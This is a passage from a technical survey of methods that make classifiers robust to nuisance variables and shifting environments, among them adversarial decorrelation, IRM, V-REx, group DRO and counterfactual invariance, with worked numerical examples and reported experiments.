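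Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the approach with two round clouds of points, the signal centred on (cos z, sin z) and the background on (−cos z, −sin z), both with a standard deviation of 0.7 in each direction. As z changes, the clouds rotate together around the origin. If the scores of signal events had the same distribution at every angle, the classifier could not tell the signal from a cloud on the opposite side, which is where the background is. A fully insensitive classifier would therefore have no separating power. This is true even if z varies over only a quarter of a circle, as it did in the experiment. The share of signal above a threshold is an analytic function of the angle, so if it is constant over a quarter of the circle, it is constant everywhere.

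A classifier that assumed z = 45° had an AUROC of 0.978 when this was correct and 0.924 when the true angle was 90°. With the correct z as an input, the AUROC was 0.978 at both angles. Assuming 45° also made z harder to estimate. For data at 90°, the classifier that did so could not distinguish 90° from 0°, because both are equally far from 45°. The classifier with z as an input could rule out the low angles. Ghosh and colleagues found no setting of an adversary that worked well at both 45° and 90°.

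Another test of the method used simulated Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons, with an uncertain tau energy scale. At the standard scale, the new classifier and an ordinary one measured the signal equally well, and one trained with an adversary did slightly worse. When the scale was 20% too low or 10% too high, the ordinary classifier became less precise, while the new one matched a network trained for the altered scale.

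This approach requires many cases that share the same value of z, and it requires simulations or labelled data at different values of z. Its goal is a precise measurement, and it gives up equal error rates. It is unsuitable for decisions about one person, or for a nuisance that varies from case to case and cannot be measured.

Ghosh and colleagues accept that reducing a classifier's dependence on a nuisance can help in a simple counting analysis, as a penalty of λ = 10 did in Louppe and colleagues' pileup test. Whether it helps depends on the size of the uncertainty. Suppose a cut on one feature reduces 100 signal and 10,000 background events to 80 and 2,000. Before the cut, the signal stands out by 1 standard deviation. After the cut, it stands out by 1.6 if the share of background that passes is uncertain by 1%, but by only 0.7 if that share is uncertain by 5%. In the 5% case, it would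 be better not to use the feature.

### Removing a difference without removing the error

Decorrelation can also make an uncertainty look smaller than it is. Physicists often cannot calculate exactly how quarks and gluons turn into the particles that reach a detector, so they run two simulation programs and treat the difference between the results as the uncertainty. Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, trained a classifier to recognise W jets, using an adversary trained to identify whether each jet came from Pythia or Herwig.

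At a threshold that kept 10% of W jets, the background rejection of an ordinary classifier differed by about 40% between the two programs. Adversarial training reduced this difference to about 20% but made the classifier less effective overall. Ghosh and Nachman then tested both classifiers on a third program, Sherpa, which was not used in the adversarial training. Adversarial training barely changed the difference between Sherpa and Pythia, so a physicist with only the first two programs would have wrongly concluded that the uncertainty had halved.

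In a second test, the classifier separated events containing a single top quark from a common background. Physicists calculate such processes as a series of smaller and smaller corrections and stop after a few. To estimate the error from leaving out the rest, they vary an arbitrary scale in the calculation between half and twice its usual value. Ghosh and Nachman stopped the top quark calculation early and used the calculation with the next correction included as a stand-in for the truth. Adversarial training cut the classifier's sensitivity to the scale by at least half, but it also halved the background rejection. The difference between the classifier's results under the two calculations stayed the same or grew.

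In both cases the adversary removed the difference that physicists used to estimate the error, but the error remained. Adding Sherpa to the training wouldn't solve this, because Sherpa may also differ from nature. Ghosh and Nachman consider decorrelation appropriate when physicists have broken an uncertainty down into all its separate sources, each with a clear statistical meaning. They advise against using it on theory uncertainties until physicists have done this.

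Later work tries to provide such a breakdown. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) represents each independent source of theory error with its own parameter. Each parameter has a true but unknown value and affects all predictions together. *Theory Uncertainties in the Extraction of α_s from Drell-Yan* (2025) explains that varying the scale is inadequate because it gives no information about how errors in different parts of a prediction are correlated. A classifier could reasonably be insensitive to such parameters, provided the list of them is complete.

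The same problem arises outside physics. If a developer trains a classifier to treat scans from two hospitals alike, then uses those same hospitals to estimate how much its performance will vary elsewhere, the estimate will be too low. The developer needs scans from a third hospital whose data wasn't used in training.

### Using unstable inputs where they help

An invariant predictor leaves out inputs whose relation to the outcome might change, but those inputs may be useful in many environments. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, propose deciding separately for each environment which inputs to use. Their main example predicts a number:

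Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where C₁, C₂ and both noises are independent with variance 1. The predictor sees C₂ and X, but not C₁. X doesn't cause Y, but it carries information about the missing cause C₁. Predicting from C₂ alone gives a mean squared error of 2, while using X as well lowers it to 1.5. If a new environment adds noise of variance w to X, the error of the second predictor rises to 1.5 + w/4, so it is worse than the first once w exceeds 2.

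The added noise increases the spread of X, which can be measured without knowing any outcomes. Zuo and Wang's algorithm uses this in three steps. It first fits a predictor for each subset of inputs, using the pooled training data. It then learns how each predictor's error varies with summaries of the inputs, such as their standard deviations and correlations, across the training environments. In a new environment, it computes the same summaries from unlabelled cases and picks the predictor with the lowest expected error, or averages several.

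They compared this with a contextual predictor, which adjusts every coefficient to the summaries and so resembles the classifier of Ghosh and colleagues. The first test was to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather, with each of 730 days as an environment. Ordinary least squares had an error of 35.08, the new algorithm 33.78 and the contextual predictor 30.37. A method that used only invariant inputs found none, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.44.

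The second test predicted income from census data, with the US states and Puerto Rico as environments. The errors, in the same order, were 0.6165, 0.6140 and 0.6134, and the differences were small compared with the variation between test sets. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summaries with fixed ones, the contextual predictor's average error rose to 1.18, mostly because its error in Alaska was 24.11. Alaska's summary lay far outside the training range, and the predictor had extrapolated its coefficients. Selecting inputs is safer in such cases because the coefficients stay fixed. Adjusting the coefficients works better when there are few inputs and the training environments cover the deployment conditions.

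Neither method can work if different changes look the same in the inputs. Suppose that noise of variance 4 enters either C₁ or X. Both changes raise the variance of X by 4 and produce the same joint distribution of C₂ and X. The predictor that uses X has an error of 2.5 in both cases, but the predictor that uses only C₂ has an error of 6 if the noise entered C₁ and 2 if it entered X. Unlabelled data are therefore not enough to choose between the predictors, and someone has to know which kind of change is possible or collect some outcomes in the new environment. The algorithm also needs training environments in which X was unreliable, since otherwise it cannot learn when to drop X.

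## How do penalties use several training environments?

All the penalties so far act on a recorded nuisance variable, but often nobody knows which variable to record. A company may notice that its filter for harmful text does worse on some websites than on others without knowing whether length, topic or slang is the reason. But it knows which website each text came from, so it can treat each website as an environment and train the classifier to rely on patterns that hold in all of them.

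Ordinary training discards this information by pooling the data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and researchers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also removed the evidence about which patterns vary from writer to writer.

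### A colour rule and a shape rule

A simplified version of Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from these digits, shows what is at stake. The digits are red or green, and a classifier can label them by colour or by shape. The two rules have these error rates:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10% | 20% | 90% |
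| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on colour, because predicting from colour gives an average training error of 15%, compared with 25% for shape. This classifier is wrong on 90% of the test images.

Minimising the worst group's risk, which Sagawa and colleagues call group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), doesn't help here. Their algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and trains the network on the weighted loss. If the two training environments are the groups, the worst error is 20% using colour and 25% using shape, so group DRO still favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this limitation is general, because under mild conditions a solution to the worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. Colour's errors in the two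 environments are 10% and 20%, so any weighted average of them is below shape's 25%.

Which rule group DRO selects depends on the groups. Suppose we split the training images by colour and label instead, as Sagawa and colleagues split Waterbirds by background and bird. The colour rule is wrong on every image in the groups where colour and label disagree, so its worst-group error is 100%, and group DRO selects the shape rule. But we can only split the images this way if someone suspected that colour matters and recorded it.

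Even with the right groups, group DRO can't improve a large network further once it fits every training example. Sagawa and colleagues had to add a stronger penalty on large weights or stop training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks.

### Testing subsets of inputs

Unlike the colour rule, the shape rule has the same error in both training environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this kind of stability to find causes. If some inputs cause Y, and the environments differ only in how the inputs arise, a prediction from those inputs works equally well in every environment.

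Invariant causal prediction tries every subset of the inputs. For each subset, it fits a regression and tests whether the relationship and the error distribution are the same in all environments. The subset of true causes passes with high probability. The method identifies an input as a cause only if that input appears in every subset that passes.

For example, suppose that Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and X₂ is Y plus more noise. X₁ has variance 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, and the noise in X₂ has variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The variance of the errors is then:

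| Inputs used | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only the subset containing X₁ alone passes, so the method correctly identifies X₁ as the cause. Using both inputs would give smaller errors in each environment, but the coefficients would differ between environments.

The method is conservative. If X₁ had the same variance in both environments, the empty subset would pass too, and the method would identify no causes. Arjovsky and colleagues found in simulations that it rejected most of the true causes as well as the false ones.

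Invariant causal prediction also has three limits that matter for classifiers. The number of subsets to test doubles with each input, so 20 inputs give about a million. The inputs must plausibly be causes of Y, and a single pixel does not cause a picture to show a cow. Finally, the noise in Y has to stay the same across environments. In the first section's example, that noise had variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the method would reject even X₁.

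### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that builds its own features, so that it can work on pixels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ and a classifier w that solve

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e.

The sum keeps the predictions accurate, and the constraint is the condition for an invariant predictor from the first section. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for a single Φ requires finding the best classifier in every environment. Repeating that search after each small change to a neural network would be far too slow.

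The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. The most obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, can grow as Φ approaches the right answer. In the first section's example, suppose Φ consists of X₁ and cX₂, and w uses only X₁. The right answer is c = 0, which removes X₂. In the environment where σ² = 10 (X₁ and the noise in Y both have this variance), the squared distance is 1.65 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1 and 8,265 at c = 0.01, because the best classifier compensates for a smaller c with a larger coefficient on cX₂. The distance drops to zero only at exactly c = 0, so training by small steps would move away from the solution.

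Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how far w is from satisfying the equations that define the best fit. In the same environment, this measure is 100c², a smooth curve with its lowest point at c = 0.

A loophole remains. Dividing Φ by 100 and multiplying w by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes this penalty 10,000 times smaller. Fixing w closes the loophole, and for linear predictors it is enough to fix w as the single number 1. Φ then becomes the whole predictor, and w is a dummy multiplier that nobody trains. The loss is

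L = Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative measures how an environment's risk changes as the multiplier w scales all the predictions up or down. For common losses such as squared error and log loss, the risk is a convex function of w, so a derivative of zero at w = 1 means that w = 1 minimizes the risk. If the derivative is zero in every environment, w = 1 is optimal in all of them. If it is negative in one environment and positive in another, scaling the predictions up would lower the risk in the first and scaling them down would lower it in the second, so the environments have no shared optimum.

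With squared error, the slope is 2E[Φ(X)(Φ(X) − Y)]. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ in the example, setting it to zero gives

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

This has to hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, which is possible only if the bracket and b² are both zero. So b = 0, and a is either 1 or 0. The solution with a = 1 is the invariant predictor X₁. The solution with a = 0 always predicts zero, and the classification loss (here the squared error) rules it out because its risk is twice as high. Two environments are enough to find the cause in this example, although the noise in Y changes.

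The colour rule fails the same test. Colour indicates the correct label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second. Suppose a classifier gives the indicated label a probability of 85%, the best single value for the pooled data. The slope of its log loss is then −0.087 in the first environment and +0.087 in the second. A shape classifier with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both. Its log loss is higher, 0.56 compared with 0.42, but its total loss including the penalty is lower once λ exceeds about 20.

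In practice, the slope comes from a small batch of cases. Squaring a noisy slope makes the penalty too large on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the slopes from two separate batches instead.

For linear problems, "Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across every other environment the theory allows, provided the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The number required grows with the number of inputs. The paper has no such theorem for neural networks, and later work found cases where the method fails.

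### Penalising unequal risks

The variance penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* is simpler. In the version called V-REx, the loss is

L = average of R_e + λ × variance of R_e.

The colour rule's errors are 0.10 and 0.20, so their average is 0.15 and their variance is 0.0025. The shape rule's errors average 0.25 and have zero variance. Shape has the lower loss when 0.15 + 0.0025λ > 0.25, which means λ > 40. The paper sums the risks instead of averaging them, which raises the threshold to 80.

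A network can also mix the two rules. If a classifier follows colour on a random share q of the images and shape on the rest, its average error is 0.25 − 0.10q and its variance is 0.0025q². The best share is q = 20/λ for any λ above 20. At λ = 40 the classifier still uses colour half the time. At λ = 100 it uses colour for a fifth of the images and has a test error of 38%, and at λ = 1,000 the test error is about 26%. So λ has to be far above the threshold to remove most of the dependence on colour.

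The name comes from a second version of the method, which extends group DRO. A mixture of the two training environments gives each a weight between 0 and 1. *Risk Extrapolation* also allows negative weights, as long as the two weights add up to 1. With weights of −1 and 2, the colour rule's error is −0.10 + 0.40 = 0.30, as if the change from the first environment to the second had continued in the same direction. Weights of −7 and 8 give 0.90, the error in the test environment. The shape rule's error stays at 0.25 for any such weights. Minimising the worst case over these imaginary environments selects the shape rule once weights below −0.5 are allowed. *Risk Extrapolation* reports that the variance penalty is simpler, more stable and more effective than this version.

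In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue that the V-REx penalty lacked theoretical support. They propose a slightly different penalty, explain why it leads to a robust predictor, and derive a way to choose its weight.

Equal risk can also lead to the wrong predictor. Take a version of the earlier linear example in which Y is X₁ plus noise N, and X₂ is Y plus noise M. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the mean squared error is

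(a + b − 1)² Var(X₁) + (b − 1)² Var(N) + b² Var(M).

If only Var(M) differs between environments, the errors are equal only when b = 0, and the best remaining predictor is X₁, the cause. If only Var(N) differs, the errors are equal only when b = 1, and the best remaining predictor is X₂, the effect. V-REx is therefore suitable when the label is equally hard to predict in all environments. IRM can handle changes in difficulty because X₁ satisfies IRM's condition in both cases.

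*Risk Extrapolation* tested this on the larger simulations designed by Arjovsky and colleagues, where each kind of input has ten dimensions. In one set-up where the noise in Y varied between environments, V-REx gave large weights to the effects of Y. The mean squared error in those weights was 19.2, compared with 0.1 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's risk, to allow for its difficulty, did not solve the problem. Noise often varies between real environments too. Scans from one hospital may be blurrier than those from another, and equalising the risks would then make the classifier worse on the clear scans.

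V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs also changes. *Risk Extrapolation* tested both on three variants of Colored MNIST, in which the training environments had different proportions of the two classes, of particular digits or of particular shades. It tried 340 random combinations of settings at each degree of imbalance. At strong imbalances, IRM never did better than guessing, whereas V-REx did, though in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three variants, respectively.

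### Matching gradients and calibration

A penalty that compares only one number per environment can miss differences that cancel out. *Fishr* (2021) instead uses the gradient of the loss for each training case, which has one entry for every weight in the network. It measures the variance of each entry within an environment and penalises differences in these variances between environments. It applies the penalty only to the final layer, and it ignores covariances between entries to save computation.

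For the colour classifier with 85% confidence, the gradient for the weight on colour is −0.15 when the colour indicates the right label and 0.85 when it doesn't. Two values that differ by 1 have a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the share of errors, so the variance is 0.09 in the first environment and 0.16 in the second. For the shape classifier, the variance of the gradient for the weight on shape is 0.19 in both environments. Comparing these variances resembles V-REx, since environments with more errors have more variable gradients, but the comparison is made separately for each feature. *Fishr* therefore describes the method as a feature-adaptive version of V-REx.

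*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) connects invariance with calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its scores are correct as probabilities, so that 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are positive. The paper requires the classifier to be calibrated in each training environment separately. A given score then means the same probability in all of them, which is the invariance condition from the first section applied to the score. The colour classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data but fails this requirement, because its 85% confidence is too low in the first environment and too high in the second.

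Calibration is a stricter check than the slope in IRMv1. Suppose half of the cases score 0.4 and 60% of them are positive, while the other half score 0.8 and 70% of them are positive. Both scores are wrong, but with squared error the slope is proportional to 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.6) + 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.7), which is zero. Scaling all the scores up or down can't improve them, so IRMv1 applies no penalty. A calibration test would detect both errors because it checks each score separately. However, it needs enough cases at each score in each environment, which is difficult when some environments are small.

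In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) writes the condition behind IRM as independence of the label and the environment given the features. This is sufficiency, with the environment in place of the group, and it differs from separation. A classifier can satisfy it and still have different false positive rates across environments, for instance because one contains more borderline cases.

### The original experiment

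The real Colored MNIST is slightly harder than the worked example, because the network has to learn the shapes. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule based on shape can be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured the images so that colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

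*Risk Extrapolation* repeated the experiment with its own methods and with worst-group training on the two environments. The accuracies were:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Worst-group training | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Risk extrapolation with negative weights | 72.4% | 66.1% |
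| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The results follow the same pattern as the worked example. Networks trained with the ordinary and worst-group methods relied mostly on colour. The three methods that compare environments lost about 16 points of training accuracy but gained about 50 points on the test images, coming within 4 to 7 points of the network given no colour information.

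These figures show how well the penalties can work with good settings, but finding those settings is a separate problem. *Risk Extrapolation* states that some of the results in this comparison came from tuning on the test set, and it took its settings from Arjovsky and colleagues. It also tested V-REx on the coloured digits in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, using only data from the training environments to choose settings. V-REx scored 52.1% and ordinary training 52.0%, and IRM did no better. Lopez-Paz, who helped develop IRM, now writes that there was limited evidence that it outperformed ordinary training.

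The penalty weight matters as the example suggests. In *Risk Extrapolation*, a weight of 100 gave the lowest worst-case risk across the two training environments, so worst-group training would select that network. Larger weights raised the training risks but made performance more consistent when the link between colour and label changed. The training risks alone would have given no reason to increase the weight beyond 100.

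### When to apply the penalty

The timing of the penalty matters as much as its weight. *Risk Extrapolation* got the best results by training with a small penalty for about 100 passes through the data and then sharply increasing it. A heavy penalty from the start pushes the network towards a constant output, which satisfies the penalty before the network has learned anything about digits.

Waiting too long also fails, because the network can memorise the flipped labels. The ordinary network must have memorised some of them, since its training accuracy is 87.4% and even the best combination of colour and shape is right only 85% of the time. With enough time it can memorise nearly all of them. The losses in both environments then approach zero, and so do their variance and the slopes in IRMv1. *Risk Extrapolation* found that ordinary training eventually minimised both penalties, although the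 network still relied on colour.

The best time for the increase was when the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new images from the same mix of environments began to grow, a sign of memorisation. This rule doesn't require test data. But it comes from the same Colored MNIST runs it explains, and the paper says it still needs testing on other tasks.

### Repairing the penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* gives a mathematical reason for this weakness. If the total loss over the training environments is at most δ, then for every environment

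slope² ≤ 2Lδ,

where L limits how quickly the slope can change as one varies the multiplier. The reason is that the loss cannot be negative. If the slope were steep while the loss was already near zero, a short step downhill would take the loss below zero. Any network with a low enough training loss therefore passes the IRMv1 test, whatever features it uses. The problem is worst for large networks, which can reach a very low loss, and for similar environments, where a spurious feature works well in all of them.

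The paper changes the penalty in two steps. First, it squares the slope for each case and then takes the average, where IRMv1 averages the slopes and then squares the result. The new quantity, J_e, is never smaller than the old one. It is also linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of the values for two environments equals the value for the corresponding mixture. This makes it possible to extrapolate in the manner of *Risk Extrapolation*. The second step is to penalise either the largest weighted sum of the J_e, with some negative weights allowed, or

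Σ_e J_e + γ × variance of J_e,

where γ sets how much the differences between environments count.

In the worked example, the colour classifier has a J_e of 0.28 in one environment and 0.49 in the other, while the shape classifier has 0.23 in both. The variance term is therefore zero for the shape classifier, as it should be. The sum is still positive because even an invariant classifier makes errors when labels are noisy, and each error contributes a squared slope. The new penalty therefore also pushes the classifier towards lower confidence in its correct predictions.

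The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than existing versions of IRM on simulated data and four image datasets. The fix is probably only partial, though. The argument that bounds the old penalty also applies to the loss on a single case if the slope for each case changes no faster than L. J_e is then at most 2L times the risk in the environment, so it also shrinks as the network memorises its training data. Extrapolation can only enlarge differences between environments that already exist in the training data.

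### Using the order of the data

All these methods need someone to divide the data into environments. This is awkward when conditions change gradually, as daylight does while a robot collects images over a day. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses the order in which the data arrived instead. It trains features that appear to come from one unchanging source when a detector processes them in sequence.

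The detector works as follows:

1. For each new case, compute the distance from its features to those of the most similar case so far.
2. Rank this distance among the distances for the earlier cases. The rank, expressed as a share between 0 and 1, is a p-value. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly and are independent of each other.
3. Bet against this even spread, starting with a capital of 1 and reinvesting everything after each case.

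Suppose a simple bet increases the capital by half when the p-value is above 0.5 and halves it when the p-value is below. If the p-values are evenly spread, the expected capital stays at 1. If new cases look unusual and 80% of the p-values exceed 0.5, the capital typically reaches about 10,800 after 50 cases. When nothing has changed, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so a high value is good evidence of a shift. Statisticians call this betting process a conformal martingale.

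Majumdar replaces the ranking and the search for the nearest case with smooth approximations, so a network can train on the result. The total loss is the task loss plus λ times the average capital. To lower this loss, the network has to remove the information that revealed the change from its features, while keeping what it needs for the task.

In one example, a simulated robot learns to imitate a person's actions. The table and bowl have one pair of colours in the first third of the demonstrations, a slightly different pair in the second, and another in the last. The detector's capital rises sharply on both the raw images and the features of an ordinarily trained network, which shows that those features encode the colours. With Majumdar's penalty, the features look unchanged throughout, and the robot can handle tables with very different colours.

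The detector can process all the features in one sequence or process each label's features separately. With one sequence, the penalty encourages independence between the features and time, so it has the usual drawback of feature matching when base rates change. Processing each label separately avoids this drawback because it encourages separation instead. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching features within each label could also solve Colored MNIST, because the mix of digits is the same in all its environments. If one environment contained more sevens and another more nines, this matching would penalise features that represent the digits' shapes.

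The method needs unshuffled data collected while the relevant conditions were changing. If a company gathers texts from all its websites in parallel, it must first put them in some order, such as one website after another, which reintroduces a division into environments. Steady capital, like an adversary that performs at chance, is also limited evidence, since a different detector might still find the change.

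## When does uniformity carry over to new conditions?

As the first section explained, separation protects a classifier's error rates when the correlation between Z and the label changes. The error rates stay the same if deployment changes only how often each value of Z occurs with each label.

The proof treats deployment as a reweighting of the training data. Let P be the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. The condition on deployment means that cases with the same label and the same Z look alike in both:

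Q(x | y, z) = P(x | y, z).

Giving each training case the weight Q(y, z)/P(y, z) therefore makes the training data match the deployment distribution. Within a class, the weights change only the mix of Z values. Under separation, scores within a class have the same distribution for every value of Z, so changing the mix leaves that distribution and the error rates at every threshold the same as in training. AUROC and the average loss within each class also stay the same. Precision and overall accuracy can still change if the base rate does.

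Few trained classifiers satisfy separation exactly. Suppose the error rate for one class differs by at most g between any two values of Z, and a share m of the class moves from some values of Z to others. The error rate for the class then changes by at most g × m. For the filter in the opening example, g is 6 points, and m is 40% when long documents grow from 10% to 50% of harmless texts. Their product is 2.4 points, which equals the rise in the false positive rate found earlier.

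The weight Q(y, z)/P(y, z) is undefined for a value of Z that never occurs in training, so the proof gives no guarantee there. Rare values are almost as much of a problem. If 10 out of 10,000 harmless training texts are long, a filter might raise no false alarms on those ten and still have a false positive rate of up to 26% on long texts (the 95% upper limit). The proof also fails if the cases themselves change, for instance when people reword harmful texts to get past the filter.

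### Does the label cause the input?

The right kind of uniformity depends on how the data arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a stricter goal, that changing Z in a single case should leave the classifier's output unchanged:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

where X(z) is the input that the case would have had if Z had been z. They call this counterfactual invariance. Nobody observes both versions of a case, so Veitch and colleagues look for a consequence of this property that ordinary data can reveal.

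If the label causes the input, the consequence is separation. For example, a reviewer's opinion of a film and the film's genre both shape the text of the review. Among reviews with the same star rating, the parts of the text that genre doesn't affect contain no information about genre, so a score based only on those parts is independent of genre.

If the input causes the label, independence can follow instead. For example, readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after they read it. The review's sentiment may correlate with these votes only because both depend on something else, such as the kind of people who buy the product.

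Suppose that half of all reviews are well written and, independently, half are for products with generous buyers. A review gets enough votes to count as helpful if it is well written or the buyers are generous. Reviews are positive 90% of the time when buyers are generous and 10% of the time otherwise. A classifier that uses only writing quality predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it satisfies independence. But it identifies only 53% of the helpful positive reviews, compared with 91% of the helpful negative ones, because negative reviews are rarely for products with generous buyers and so usually have to be well written to count as helpful. Penalizing violations of separation would push the classifier away from writing quality, even though that is the feature it should use.

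If sentiment later stops correlating with the buyers' generosity, both rates become 67%. Cases with the same label and Z no longer look as they did in training, so the proof above doesn't apply. The classifier's overall error stays at 25% because the link between writing and votes hasn't changed.

Separation is the right condition even when the input causes the label, if Z and the label correlate only because of how someone selected the data and Z has no other bearing on the label. Keeping only films with at least 100 reviews, for example, could create such a correlation.

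These rules make it harder to choose a penalty for the harmful-text filter, because two datasets with the same texts can require different penalties depending on what the label records. If the label records what the writer intended, the label causes the text, and separation is appropriate. If it records a moderator's judgement after reading the text, the text causes the label, and independence may be appropriate.

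Veitch and colleagues also prove that, among all counterfactually invariant predictors, the one with the lowest risk in training also has the lowest risk in deployment. This requires that the causal relationships and the base rate stay the same, and that only the correlation created by shared causes or selection changes. When the input causes the label, the proof needs further assumptions, including that Z has no real bearing on the label and, if there is a shared cause, that its effect on the label adds to the input's.

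This predictor does not always have the best worst-case performance, because it ignores everything that Z influences. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which makes the review more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore this extra detail even if it is useful in every condition.

### Testing the causal rule

Veitch and colleagues tested these rules by training BERT, a language model, with an MMD penalty applied either across all cases (for independence) or within each label (for separation). In the first experiment, the model predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews, and the researchers added suffixes to words such as "the" and "a" to encode an artificial Z. Changing the suffixes changed the predicted rating in 1.4% of reviews with the separation penalty and in 2.8% with the best independence penalty. A strong independence penalty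 also reduced accuracy considerably.

The wrong penalty can be worse than none. In another experiment, BERT predicted whether a reviewed product had the category tag "Clothing", a case where the label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues swapped positive and negative adjectives to test whether sentiment affected the predictions. The independence penalty made the predictions more sensitive to these swaps than ordinary training did.

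Veitch and colleagues also trained models to predict helpfulness from reviews in which sentiment matched the label 30% of the time. When this rose to 80% in the test data, an ordinarily trained model did worse than guessing, while models with a suitable independence penalty kept more of their accuracy. In both this experiment and the clothing one, they created the correlation themselves, by selecting reviews or by changing how many votes counted as helpful. The results therefore support the theory in cases designed to satisfy its assumptions.

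A further test used a correlation already present in a collection of sentence pairs. Annotators had written the second sentence of each pair to fit a label, and they often used words such as "not" when the label was "contradiction". The separation penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, while the independence penalty did no better than ordinary training. But when the separation penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, so accuracy on the worst combination fell to zero.

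### Correlations that the nuisance creates

Sometimes an input predicts the label only because Z affects the input and also correlates with the label. Weighting each training case by P(y)P(z)/P(y, z) removes the correlation between Z and the label. For example, if Z and a balanced label agree in 90% of cases, cases where they agree get a weight of 0.56 and cases where they disagree get a weight of 5. After weighting, base rates are equal at every value of Z, so independence and separation no longer conflict. Planing, a reweighting method used in physics, does much the same with mass.

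Weighting doesn't guarantee either of them, though. Suppose that Y and Z are each 1 or −1, and that the only input is X = Y + Z. When Y and Z agree, X is 2 or −2 and reveals the label. When they disagree, X is 0, and the classifier has to guess. Its accuracy is 95% if Y and Z agree in 90% of cases and 55% if they agree in 10%. Weighting doesn't change these accuracies, because the best prediction at each value of X is the same with or without it.

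A separation penalty would make this classifier useless by forcing it to give every case the same score. Positive cases have X = 2 or X = 0, depending on Z, so these two inputs would need the same score. Negative cases have X = 0 or X = −2, so these would need the same score too. But if the classifier also had Z as an input, it could compute X − Z and recover the label perfectly. Once the data have been weighted, Z alone does not help predict the label, but it is still worth keeping because it helps to correct X.

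### Matching features when label frequencies change

Methods such as CORAL and domain-adversarial training match features between the training environment and unlabelled data from deployment. If the features match exactly, the classifier makes positive predictions at the same rate in both. Zhao and Gordon's limit for two groups then applies to training and deployment, so their error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

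For example, the filter from the first section catches 80% of harmful texts and flags 10% of harmless ones. Its error is 15% in training, where half of the texts are harmful, and 11% in deployment, where only 10% are. A filter with matched features and the same training error would have an error of at least 25% in deployment, because its training and deployment errors must add up to at least 40 points. Lowering its training error would raise that minimum, to 40% if it made no errors in training.

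Equal base rates don't make matching safe either. Without deployment labels, training can match the harmful texts of one environment to the harmless texts of the other. The features would then have identical distributions in both environments, but the classifier could misclassify every deployment text even if it classified every training text correctly.

### How many environments does IRM need?

The guarantees of Veitch and colleagues require a recorded Z. Methods such as IRM, which looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every environment, try to manage with environment labels alone. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, a label y of 1 or −1 produces two sets of features:

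z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I).

The means and variances of z_c are the same in every environment, while those of z_e depend on the environment e. The input x is some function of both z_c and z_e, and each environment has unlimited training data.

If that function is linear and IRM learns a linear representation, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than spurious dimensions (the dimensions of z_e). Otherwise, its solution relies on spurious features. There is even a predictor that uses only spurious features and has lower training risk than the best invariant one.

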